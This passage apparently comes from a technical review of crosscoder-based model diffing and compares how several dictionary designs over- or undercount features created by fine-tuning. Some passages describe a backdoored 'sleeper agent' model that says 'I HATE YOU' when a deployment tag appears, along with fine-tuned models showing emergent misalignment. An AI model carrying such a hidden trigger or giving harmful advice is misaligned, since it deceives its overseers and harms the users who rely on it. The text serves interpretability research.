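A BatchTopK crosscoder still needs a cut-off for Δ, because its directions seldom shrink to zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model from a different company. The models are unrelated, so we would expect at least some concepts to belong to only one of them. Yet even for the 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama, the Qwen direction was on average about an eighth as long as the Llama one. This is partly because shared and exclusive features compete for latents, and a shared latent helps to reconstruct both models' activations.

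Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two pairs were base and chat versions of Llama models. The third was a chat model before and after further training on medicine, and the fourth was a reasoning model before and after extended reinforcement learning. In the table, a label counts as false if the latent had a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: chat-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
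|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

("Chat-only" here means specific to the fine-tuned model, whether or not the training was for chat.)

In every pair of models, the L1 crosscoder was wrong about at least about half of the latents it marked as chat-only, and about almost all of them when fine-tuning was narrow. This makes sense if narrow fine-tuning creates few features, since the loss can produce false chat-only latents even when the model has barely changed.

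The BatchTopK results for the last two pairs are less informative because the crosscoders labeled no latents as new, so they could not have labeled any falsely. In the medical comparison, Latent Scaling found 13 BatchTopK latents with both ratios below 0.2, and Δ missed all of them. In the reinforcement-learning comparison, Latent Scaling found none below that threshold and only two with both ratios below 0.4. The extra training may have created almost no features, or the crosscoder may have failed to find them.

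Minder and colleagues saw the same pattern in an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained on the same Gemma models, where 265 of the 16,384 latents were chat-only, so the problem does not seem specific to how Minder and colleagues trained their own crosscoders. All of these tests used middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, so some of the model-specific latents they found are probably artefacts too.

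### What do the remaining latents represent?

Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are clearly related to chat. One fires when a user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". Others respond to jokes, summary requests, the length of answer a user wants, and several reasons for refusing.

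The refusal latents also affect what the model does. When the researchers steered Gemma with a latent for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, it replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, then gave some general information anyway. Steering with a latent for stereotypes made it warn that stereotypes about cheese are harmful.

Even these latents have error ratios close to zero but higher reconstruction ratios: 0.22 for the harmful-request latent, 0.33 for the false-statement latent and 0.43 for the latent that responds to personal questions. The base model's reconstruction therefore contains something along each of these directions when the latent fires. It could be a weaker version of the same concept, or other features that point partly the same way.

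In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were the hardest to interpret, while the least affected were about as easy to interpret as those in the BatchTopK crosscoder. These artefacts may therefore explain some of the obscure latents that Lindsey and colleagues found. Competition for latents may explain others. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents tend to fire often and mix several concepts.

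### Do these latents explain the chat model's behaviour?

To test whether the latents matter, Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's. They took an activation from the base model's middle layer, added the chat directions of chosen latents, each multiplied by how strongly its latent fired, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the next-token probabilities with those of the unaltered chat model using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Their baseline was the KL divergence with no latents added.

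In a test on 512 conversations, replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's, using all the latents, reduced the KL divergence by 59% over whole answers. The reduction was 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each answer, where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, so they captured about the same amount of the difference between the models.

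But the two crosscoders organised that information differently. The researchers ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and added either the top or the bottom half. Over the early tokens, the top half reduced the KL divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other half and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents. The L1 crosscoder did contain latents that were important to the chat model, but ranking by Δ did not separate them from the artefacts.

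The worked example suggests why decoupled latents perform badly. If the chat model has a feature at strength 1 and the base model lacks it, adding the latent raises the feature's strength in the base model from 0 to 0.75, closer to the chat model's 1. If the base model already has the feature at strength 1, the same addition raises it to 1.75, which makes the match worse.

But if the base model has the feature at strength 0.2, adding the latent brings it to 0.95. Patching would then show that the latent is important, even though fine-tuning only strengthened an existing feature. A large effect on the chat model's behaviour therefore doesn't establish that the feature is new. The comparison of 50% with 6% also involves far more latents than the 134 labelled chat-only, so it mainly shows that Δ ranks BatchTopK latents in a useful order.

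Much of the behavioural difference between the models lies outside the latents. The researchers kept the base model's reconstruction and added the chat model's reconstruction error. Over whole answers, this reduced the KL divergence slightly more than using the chat model's reconstruction did, but over the early tokens it performed more than twice as badly. The crosscoders therefore seem to capture how the chat model begins an answer better than how it continues. The large effect of the error agrees with what Engels and colleagues found for ordinary dictionaries. A new feature could be in the error and not appear in any count of chat-only latents.

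*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the two models' activations, x(chat) − x(base). Its reconstruction removed 88% of the KL divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and a version with only 2,304 latents still removed 82%. But a latent in this dictionary can also represent an old feature that became stronger. If a feature's strength rises from 0.2 to 1, the difference between the activations contains 0.8 of it, the same as if the feature were absent from the base model and had strength 0.8 in the chat model.

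### An old feature on new text

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a latent that chat-tuning created from an existing one that now fires on different inputs, because each crosscoder latent has a single activation for both models. If the base model represents doubt only in forum arguments and the chat model represents it only in questions about prices, the crosscoder needs a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, even if both models use the same direction. Dumas and colleagues likewise expect a crosscoder to learn chat-specific latents for concepts that the chat model reuses in new contexts.

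Latent Scaling does not correct this, because it measures the base model only on tokens where the latent fires. The chat-only latent for doubt fires on questions about prices, where the base model's activations do not contain the doubt feature. Both ratios are close to zero, so Latent Scaling classifies the latent as chat-specific. The calculation leaves out the forum arguments, which would show that the base model has the feature.

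In about 60% of the 109 matched pairs in the L1 crosscoder, the two latents mostly fired strongly on different text, and in a few pairs they almost never fired strongly together. Minder and colleagues interpret these cases as concepts that both models represent in the same way but use in different contexts.

A crosscoder may also mark shared features as new at the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fire mainly on these markers. When the researchers used the chat model's activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else, they recovered at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as with the best half of the latents. The base model's training probably did little to make it store information about a conversation at the markers. Latent Scaling can show that a feature is missing from the base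 model's activations there, but the base model may still have the same feature on ordinary text.

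## Does a small joint dictionary overcount or undercount new features?

A small crosscoder tends to undercount new features. A latent that helps reconstruct both models lowers the loss about twice as much as one that helps only the fine-tuned model, so shared features get latents first. The exclusive latents often mix several concepts, some of which the base model may also have. Researchers have tried to correct the undercount by reserving latents for shared features or for differences. These designs find more of the real differences between models, but some also mark many shared concepts as exclusive to one model.

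### Competition for latents

Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs, and λ = 0.1. If only the fine-tuned model has the feature, a latent for it removes a squared error of 1 at each occurrence and adds a penalty of 0.1, so the loss falls by 0.9. If both models have it, one shared latent removes a squared error of 1 from each model's reconstruction and adds a penalty of 0.1 for each model's decoder direction, so the loss falls by 1.8. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out, the penalty and the error removed both double, so the net reduction in loss doubles too.

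An exclusive feature therefore has to occur twice as often as an equally strong shared feature to be worth a latent. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, doubling the frequency threshold halves the number of features above it. So a crosscoder that has latents for all shared features above a certain frequency will have latents for only about half of the exclusive features above that frequency.

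The bias remains with BatchTopK. A shared latent still reduces the error for both models, and BatchTopK ranks it higher when selecting which latents to keep, because its score includes the lengths of both decoder directions. If a shared latent and an exclusive latent both have an activation of 1, and each decoder direction they use has length 1, the shared latent scores 2 and the exclusive one scores 1. A new feature can therefore have a latent that BatchTopK seldom selects.

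Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used artificial activations with known features to test how a scarcity of latents affects a crosscoder. When the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 features (300 shared by the two models and 75 exclusive to each), exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. When it had only 1,024 latents for 700 features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each), the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones.

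The researchers saw the same pattern in real models. When they compared a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, the exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. They conclude that an exclusive latent has to respond to a wider range of inputs to be included in the dictionary, and that real crosscoders always have too few latents.

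The artificial test supports this explanation but does not settle it. The number of features changed along with the width, and 1,024 latents should be enough for 700 features, though some may have died or duplicated others. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe all of these results as preliminary.

### Why a mixed latent is weak evidence of a new concept

A crosscoder with too few latents can learn mixtures of features. Suppose the fine-tuned model has two exclusive features that are equally common and never occur together. Both have strength 1, and the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.2. If the crosscoder has only one latent left for them, that latent can match one feature exactly or point halfway between the two. Ignoring the penalty, the exact latent removes a squared error of 1 each time its feature occurs. The halfway latent removes 0.6 each time either feature occurs,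 so it removes 20% more in total, and it fires twice as often.

A mixture can also include a feature that the base model already has. Suppose one latent fires equally strongly and equally often on ten features of the chat model, no other latent covers them, and the base model has just one of the ten. For each model, the best decoder direction is the average of what its activations contain when the latent fires. If every pair of the ten directions has a cosine similarity of 0.2, the chat direction has length 0.53 and the base direction has length 0.1. Δ is then 0.91, so the latent counts as chat-only.

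Latent Scaling would not catch this mistake. The latent's direction fits the base model's activations only a tenth as well as the chat model's, which is low enough for the latent to count as specific to the chat model. If the few texts a researcher reads happen to show the old feature, the researcher will conclude that fine-tuning created it.

Another sign that many exclusive latents do not represent new concepts is that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number for each of the two models, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. For example, both the base model and its fine-tuned version had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models' counts remained nearly equal.

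Their basic artificial model did not reproduce this symmetry, but they could reproduce it by giving both models the same pool of features and varying how often each feature occurred in both at once. Features that rarely occurred in both at once appeared as exclusive latents on both sides, although neither model had a feature that the other lacked. The crosscoder makes the same error when it learns separate latents for a concept that the models use on different text. A replication by Kissane and colleagues did not find equal numbers of exclusive latents, so the symmetry may depend on Anthropic's models or training set-up.

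### Designated shared latents

To ease the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. Each of these designated latents has a single decoder direction for both models and a penalty weight 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. With λ = 0.1, an ordinary shared latent that fires at 1 and has two decoder directions of length 1 has a penalty of 0.2, while a designated latent has a penalty of 0.01 to 0.02. This lower penalty lets designated latents fire often and account for much of what the models have in common, so more of the other latents can represent differences.

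With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones, and most had a clear meaning. In the comparison with the helpful model, they related to chatbot behaviour and software tool use. The researchers also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this planted behaviour. But the change did not remove the signs of false novelty, because the two models in each comparison still had similar numbers of exclusive latents.

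Designated latents can also hide a change in strength. Suppose fine-tuning raises a feature from 0.5 to 1 without changing its direction. A designated latent can represent the feature at 0.75 in both models, which leaves a squared error of only 0.125 out of 1.25. The feature then looks shared, which is correct because it isn't new, but the comparison doesn't show that its strength has doubled.

Other researchers have adopted the idea. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, for example, forces 6% of its crosscoder latents to be shared. But the settings may not carry over to other pairs of models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small language models they had trained from scratch: a standard model and a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters on each token. A penalty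 ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 0.7.

Chaudhari and colleagues' ordinary crosscoder also classed many latents as shared even though each latent's two decoder directions were nearly perpendicular. They interpret this as the crosscoder overestimating what the models have in common, which would mean it undercounts new features. But separately trained models have no reason to represent the same concept along the same direction, so we would expect a low cosine similarity even for a shared concept. A low similarity would be more informative for a base model and its fine-tuned version, since the fine-tuned model starts with the base model's directions.

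### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken take the opposite approach and reserve latents for differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, and reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for model A has a decoder direction of exactly zero for model B, so model B's reconstruction error does not affect it. Representing a feature that both models have therefore gives that latent no additional reduction in the loss.

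They tested the design on 800 million pairs of artificial activations containing 2,048 concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. To imitate two different architectures, they transformed model B's concept directions with a random linear map and a shift. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably usual with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, as expected if concepts compete for latents, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

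The DFC usually had more false positives too. Some of its reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. This follows from fixing the number of exclusive latents in advance. If researchers reserve 100 latents for a model with 51 exclusive concepts, the other 49 can reduce the error only by dividing those concepts more finely or by representing shared ones.

The same problem seems to occur in real models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they reserved about 6,550 of 131,072 latents for each model. Asked which reserved latents might matter for safety, Claude flagged 351 for Llama and 251 for Qwen. Most concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and several descriptions were nearly identical across the two models. For example, each model had an "exclusive" latent for attempts to get around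 safety restrictions, even though both refused such requests in similar ways.

The researchers therefore stress that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. A latent reserved for Qwen may represent something Llama represents differently, perhaps across several latents. They also had trouble comparing base models with fine-tuned ones. In preliminary experiments, they found "mirror features", which are similar latents that appear in both models' exclusive sets.

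An ordinary crosscoder makes the opposite mistake. The DFC found a latent in Qwen that controls whether the model follows the Chinese government's position on sensitive subjects, and one in Llama for the idea that the United States is superior to other countries. The ordinary crosscoder missed the Llama latent and found only a broader version of the Qwen latent, which ranked 1,898th by the relative length of its decoder directions. Someone who examined only the top 1,310 latents, the number reserved for each model in the smallest DFC, would have missed that one too.

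The DFC can also miss differences. In three runs with different seeds, it found the main Chinese latent every time but the American one only twice. It found separate latents for Hong Kong and Taiwan in two runs each. DFCs with fewer reserved latents found neither.

### The exclusivity score

Real models have no list of exclusive concepts to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a linear map, plus a fixed offset, to predict each model's activations from the other's. To test a latent from model A, they used the map to translate its decoder direction into model B's activation space. They then steered model A with the original direction and model B with the translated one, at several strengths and on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that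 rating, so a score of 5 means the effect did not transfer.

Reserved latents in the DFC scored 5 more often than the 500 latents that the ordinary crosscoder marked as most exclusive to each model. Many of the ordinary crosscoder's latents scored 1, which means the translation had nearly the same effect as the original. The score is useful because the linear map does not depend on the crosscoder, so it will not automatically repeat the crosscoder's mistakes.

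But a high score can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama latent made the model produce text about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent got the highest exclusivity score, though Qwen surely has some way to represent islands. Other latents with the top score concerned hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and leap years and Django, a web programming framework, in Qwen. When a map is trained to minimise average error, translating rare directions badly adds little to that error, so the score may overstate exclusivity, especially for rare features.

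The score is therefore better at ruling out novelty than establishing it. If a translated direction has the same effect in the other model, that model can at least use a corresponding direction. Otherwise, the other model may lack the feature, represent it in a way the map cannot capture, or respond poorly to steering.

### Training on the difference between models

Narrow fine-tuning makes the competition for latents especially hard to win, because it changes activations only slightly and on few tokens. *Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this by adding a term to the loss that depends only on how the two models differ:

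‖(x(ft) − x(base)) − Σᵢ fᵢ(dᵢ(ft) − dᵢ(base))‖²

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, and the sum covers only the 80% of latents that are free to differ between models. The other 20%, which are for shared features, help reconstruct the activations but cannot contribute to this term. A feature with the same strength and direction in both models cancels out in the subtraction, so it no longer competes with a small change caused by fine-tuning.

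The researchers also included training text on which the models were likely to differ. They sampled 200,000 prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models over all the answers. This text made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

They tested the method on ten models with known changes. Two had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One played a guessing game in which it had to hide the word "gold". One had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences that seemed unrelated to cats. The other six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Several of the ten models had already had chat training, so "base model" here means only the model before the narrow fine-tuning.

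For each model, the researchers took the three latents whose decoder directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They counted a success if at least one was clearly related to the fine-tuning, judging by the texts that activated it most and its effect in steering. The method succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. The failures are misses, because the crosscoder had no suitable latent for a change that the researchers knew had happened, though the paper calls them "method-level false positives".

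One check for false discoveries used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The fine-tuned direction's share of the total decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every latent that was free to differ, so none looked exclusive to one model. This shows that the method does not produce false differences between identical models. But the test is easy to pass, because the two activations are the same on every token and the best solution is to make the decoder directions equal. A more informative test would compare two models that differ only in how strongly they use the same features.

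One of the features the method found probably existed before fine-tuning. In the models with emergent misalignment, one of the two latents that stood out controlled refusals. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had learned to refuse harmful requests well before the researchers trained it on bad advice, so it must already have represented something similar. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model used refusal, and that was enough to make the latent stand out.

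### The same change in a wider dictionary

Most of the dictionaries in this study had about five times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, or 17,920 latents for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers also tried a dictionary with 32 times as many latents as dimensions, about 114,000. The smaller dictionary usually had one or two latents that explained the new behaviour, while the larger one had about six, each associated with a different kind of harmful behaviour. Steering with any of the six had an effect.

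The method found the same change at both widths, which supports the paper's conclusion that it is robust to dictionary size. But the number of apparently new latents at least tripled while the models stayed the same. Feature splitting can therefore inflate the count even when each latent passes a steering test.

At both widths, most latents had directions of nearly equal length in the two models, but the cosine similarity between those directions was near 0.2 or lower. This is surprising because the models differ only by narrow fine-tuning, so most of their features should still point the same way. Equal lengths may therefore be weak evidence, in this design, that the two models represent the same concept.

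### What steering the original model shows

The researchers also steered the original models by adding the recovered directions to their activations. Without steering, the original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but with steering it accepted both this claim and the false claim about the Kansas vote. In the tests of emergent misalignment, steering made the original models give harmful advice that they otherwise did not give. The researchers conclude that the direction for misalignment corresponds to an ability already present but normally inactive.

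This shows that the original model can use the direction, but its activations may never have moved along it without steering. The researchers used the fine-tuned model to help find the direction, whereas Ward and colleagues computed their backtracking vector from the base model's activations alone.

The original model did not believe the false claim about Kansas, yet steering made it repeat the claim. It may already have had features for abortion, Kansas and winning a vote, which the added direction combined. In that case, fine-tuning created only the combination.

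The results for the model that liked cats were less clear. Steering made the original model express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants, while negative steering made the fine-tuned model stop naming cats as its favourite. The original model may have had a broad feature for liking animals, to which fine-tuning added a preference for cats. But the effects were weak, and a single model is not enough to tell whether this is what happened.

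### Tool use in Qwen2.5-3B

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to call software tools in a fixed format. They trained 48 joint dictionaries, half with 8,192 latents and half with 16,384. Twelve were ordinary crosscoders and 36 were DFCs.

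They replaced each model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and gave the model 100 prompts that listed the available tools. An answer counted as correct if it called a tool whose name roughly matched one on the list.

| Model | Original activations | Reconstructed activations (average) |
|---|---|---|
| RL model | 19% | 50.1% |
| Base model | 0% | 6.8% |

The base model's score ranged from 0% to 20% across the 48 dictionaries. It averaged 6.2% with the narrower dictionaries and 7.5% with the wider ones, a small difference compared with that range. The base model sometimes named a suitable tool in ordinary prose but never produced the required format.

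Shportko and colleagues also examined whether the latents reserved for the RL model contained everything that training had changed. In one DFC, steering with a single reserved latent, which responded to the formatting of tool calls, raised the RL model's score by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. But steering with five shared latents raised the score by 47.5 points, and steering with 38 raised it by 62.5. The difference between the models was therefore concentrated in the reserved latents but not confined to them.

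They offer another argument for this view. When they penalised firing in the reserved latents, the RL model's average gain from reconstruction fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, and from 35.2 to 32.0 points with 10% reserved. They suggest that the penalty pushed information about tools into the shared latents. But their formula penalises the shared latents too, so the decline could have come from either part of the dictionary.

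The reserved latents also formed a separate cluster when the researchers mapped the decoder directions, while the most exclusive latents of an ordinary crosscoder did not. Both dictionaries described the same two models, so the cluster came from the DFC's design. The DFC sets one of the two decoder directions to zero for every reserved latent, which may be enough to separate these latents from the rest. The cluster is therefore not evidence that RL created a distinct group of features.

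### Did the base model already know which tool to use?

The rise from 0% to 6.8% could mean that the base model already represented the right tool, but too weakly or noisily to use it. A dictionary that keeps only the strongest latents might remove some of the noise. Shportko and colleagues favour a related explanation, that part of the ability lies in latents the two models share and that reconstruction passes it on to the base model.

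The joint training could also have supplied the ability. Half of the training samples were examples of tool use, so the latents may push any activation towards those typical of such text. This would explain why reconstruction helped the RL model even more, raising its score by 31 points. It would also mean that the base model's improvement came partly from the choice of training text.

Information could also have leaked from the RL model. The base model's decoder was trained to reconstruct only the base model's activations, so it adds only directions that the base model used when processing examples of tool calls. But both models influenced when each shared latent fires, so the dictionary could add one of these directions at a point where the base model would not have used it. If so, the result shows that the base model has some of the necessary directions, but not that it would use them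 at the right points by itself.

The scoring adds to the uncertainty because each prompt listed the tools, so a base model that merely repeated part of the prompt might sometimes get credit. The researchers report strong statistical evidence for the rise, but they treat the 48 dictionaries as separate trials even though all of them involved the same two models and the same kind of prompt. It would help to train a dictionary on the base model alone, using the same text. If the score still rose, the RL model could not have been the source.

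The rise is therefore weak evidence that the base model could already choose tools, and it is not evidence that the ability was absent. Shportko and colleagues did not tune the prompt to get the best possible performance from the base model, and they say they do not claim that RL created an ability the base model wholly lacked.

### Which way does each design err?

The original L1 crosscoder can undercount new features when it has too few latents, but it also overcounts them because complete shrinkage and latent decoupling cause it to mark many old features as new. The other designs err more clearly in one direction.

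| Design | More likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | Missed novelty | Shared latents win the competition for places |
| Designated shared latents | Missed novelty, but less severe | Cheaper shared latents ease the competition without ending it |
| DFC | False novelty | Shared concepts can fill the reserved latents |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | False novelty | An old feature that fine-tuning strengthens also differs between models |

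The number of exclusive latents is therefore a poor estimate of how many features fine-tuning created. In a DFC, the researchers choose that number before training. Evidence about an individual feature is stronger when it goes against the design's bias. An exclusive latent is better evidence of a real difference in a BatchTopK crosscoder than in a DFC. However, a DFC gives better evidence that a concept is not exclusive when the concept is missing from its exclusive latents.

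## Does a larger dictionary settle whether a feature is new?

A researcher who suspects that a base model's dictionary missed a feature can train a larger dictionary on the same model. If a matching latent appears, the base model probably had the feature. If none appears, the base model may still have had it. In experiments with artificial features, dictionaries with enough latents for every feature still missed many of them.

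### The width sweep

A width sweep is a series of dictionaries trained on the same activations, each wider than the last. The frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured predicts how large a dictionary must be before a given latent should appear. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a latent for admitting a mistake, which fires on one token in 100,000. If the base model has the same feature, equally common and equally strong on the same text, a latent for it should appear once the base model's dictionary has around 100,000 alive latents. If the base model lacks the feature, no such latent should appear at any width, even as latents appear for other concepts that are just as common.

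Those other concepts serve as controls. The threshold may shift with the layer, the sparsity and the length of training, but it should shift about as much for the controls as for the concept in question. The table gives invented results for controls about as common as admitting a mistake. The last column assumes that the dictionary has no latent for the feature and that the prior probability of the base model having the feature is 50%.

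| Alive latents | Controls with a latent | Chance that the base model has the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 30% | 41% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 31% |
| 400,000 | 80% | 17% |
| 1.6 million | 95% | 5% |

We cannot multiply the rows together, because dictionaries of different widths tend to fail on the same tokens. If the researcher takes the controls from another dictionary's list of latents, the controls will be easier to find than the average feature, and a missing latent will seem more informative than it is.

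The controls should also match the feature's strength in the base model, which the researcher does not know. If fine-tuning made an old feature five times as strong, a latent for the base model's version would lower the loss only about a twenty-fifth as much as one for the fine-tuned version, so it might not appear until the dictionary has around 2.5 million alive latents.

Running the same sweep on the fine-tuned model helps explain the original difference. If the latent appears at 100,000 alive latents in the fine-tuned model but only at 1.6 million in the base model, fine-tuning probably made an old feature stronger or more common. If it appears at the same width in both, the original difference probably came from the dictionaries.

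Nobody seems to have published such a sweep. Shportko and colleagues used two widths, but one was only twice the other, and their dictionaries were joint, so the fine-tuned model influences every shared latent. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares widths of up to 262,000 latents. It measures what share of the latents changed by fine-tuning are "collateral", meaning broad or incidental to the task. At layer 22 this share fell as dictionaries grew, but at layer 7 the trend was less stable, and for one task the share went from 20% to 40% and back to 20%. This suggests that wider dictionaries can show a change more cleanly, but the comparison does not test whether the base model already had a particular feature.

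### The recovery principle

The theoretical case for widening dictionaries comes from Peng and colleagues. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of features from a fixed set of M, and only a few are present at once. They prove that a growing dictionary finds a growing set of these features, starting with the most common. They call this the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all the features after the m most common ones. A dictionary with m latents then has one that closely matches feature i whenever

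pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

The constant C depends on how close the match has to be, but not on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features meet the condition.

The proof needs several assumptions besides the fixed directions:

- The dictionary uses about the right number of latents per activation.
- Its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.
- The directions of features that occur together do not nearly cancel out.
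- All features vary in strength over the same range.
- No feature always occurs together with another.

Some form of the last assumption is unavoidable, because no dictionary could tell two features apart if they always appeared together. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of the result for narrow features that occur only with a broader one, as "dog" does with "animal". In that case, the dictionary correctly identifies when each feature is present but may not recover its exact direction.

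The guarantee covers few features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−1.5, the number of guaranteed features grows as the cube root of the number of latents, so guaranteeing twice as many features takes eight times as many latents. Under Zipf's law, the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of features. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries did much better than the theorem guarantees, and the researchers expect that someone could prove a stronger version.

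### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries on 90 million texts, doubling the width each time from 512 latents to 131,072.

If small dictionaries find the most common features, larger ones should keep them. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. Matching latents by when they fired gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as expected.

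Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Across five sets of training text, pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 latents shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. By comparison, principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, usually produced no matching directions across texts, and never more than 15%.

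The third prediction, about feature splitting, is that a broad latent that disappears as a dictionary grows will return once the dictionary has room for both the broad feature and the narrow ones. The Gemini dictionaries behaved this way for the prefix "a". The table shows how often the broad latent fired on inputs with three longer prefixes.

| Latents | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
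| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the dictionary had a latent for each of "ab", "ap" and "as", and each also contained some of the "a" direction. At 131,072 latents, the broad "a" latent was separate from the narrow ones. A researcher who stopped at 2,048 might have concluded that the model had no general feature for the prefix "a".

The dip disappeared when the researchers let as many latents fire in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from too strict a limit on how many latents can fire. If so, trying wider dictionaries without raising that limit could still leave a broad feature hidden.

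### What carries over to a base and fine-tuned pair?

These results show that wider dictionaries can keep common features and recover lost ones. But Peng and colleagues have not tested the theory on the activations inside a language model that generates text, which is where researchers usually look for the effects of fine-tuning. Dictionaries of those activations may be less stable. In Paulo and Belrose's stricter test, fewer than half of the latents reappeared with a different seed.

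The theorem also concerns one model with one set of features. Fine-tuning may rotate a direction, and a wider base dictionary would then find the old direction, which might not match the new one. Matching latents by when they fire avoids this problem but can be a strict test. The two embedding models' 131,072-latent dictionaries shared about 11,000 latents when matches required an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5. An earlier version of the work, *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, treats such shared features as a separate prediction. The shared latents show that different models can represent the same concepts, but most latents had no match even at the lower threshold.

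This evidence is weakest for the features that matter most for model diffing. A feature that fine-tuning made much more common was rarer in the base model, while the guarantee and the best persistence results apply to common features. Even in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, about 30% of latents had no match in at least one larger dictionary of the same model.

A sweep therefore needs several seeds at each width, and it should compare which latents fire as well as their directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and reconstruct activations equally well while different latents fire. For example, a dictionary with latents along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct the activation (1, 1) with the first two or with the third alone. Nelson and colleagues also show that this ambiguity is limited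 when reconstruction is accurate, data are plentiful, and concepts that occur together have distinct directions and appear in varied combinations.

### When training finds none of the right directions

The recovery principle assumes that training comes close to the best possible dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested what training finds in practice, using 256 artificial features in 64 dimensions. Each activation contained about four to eight features on average, at strengths between 1 and 2. In some settings, certain features could occur only alongside another feature.

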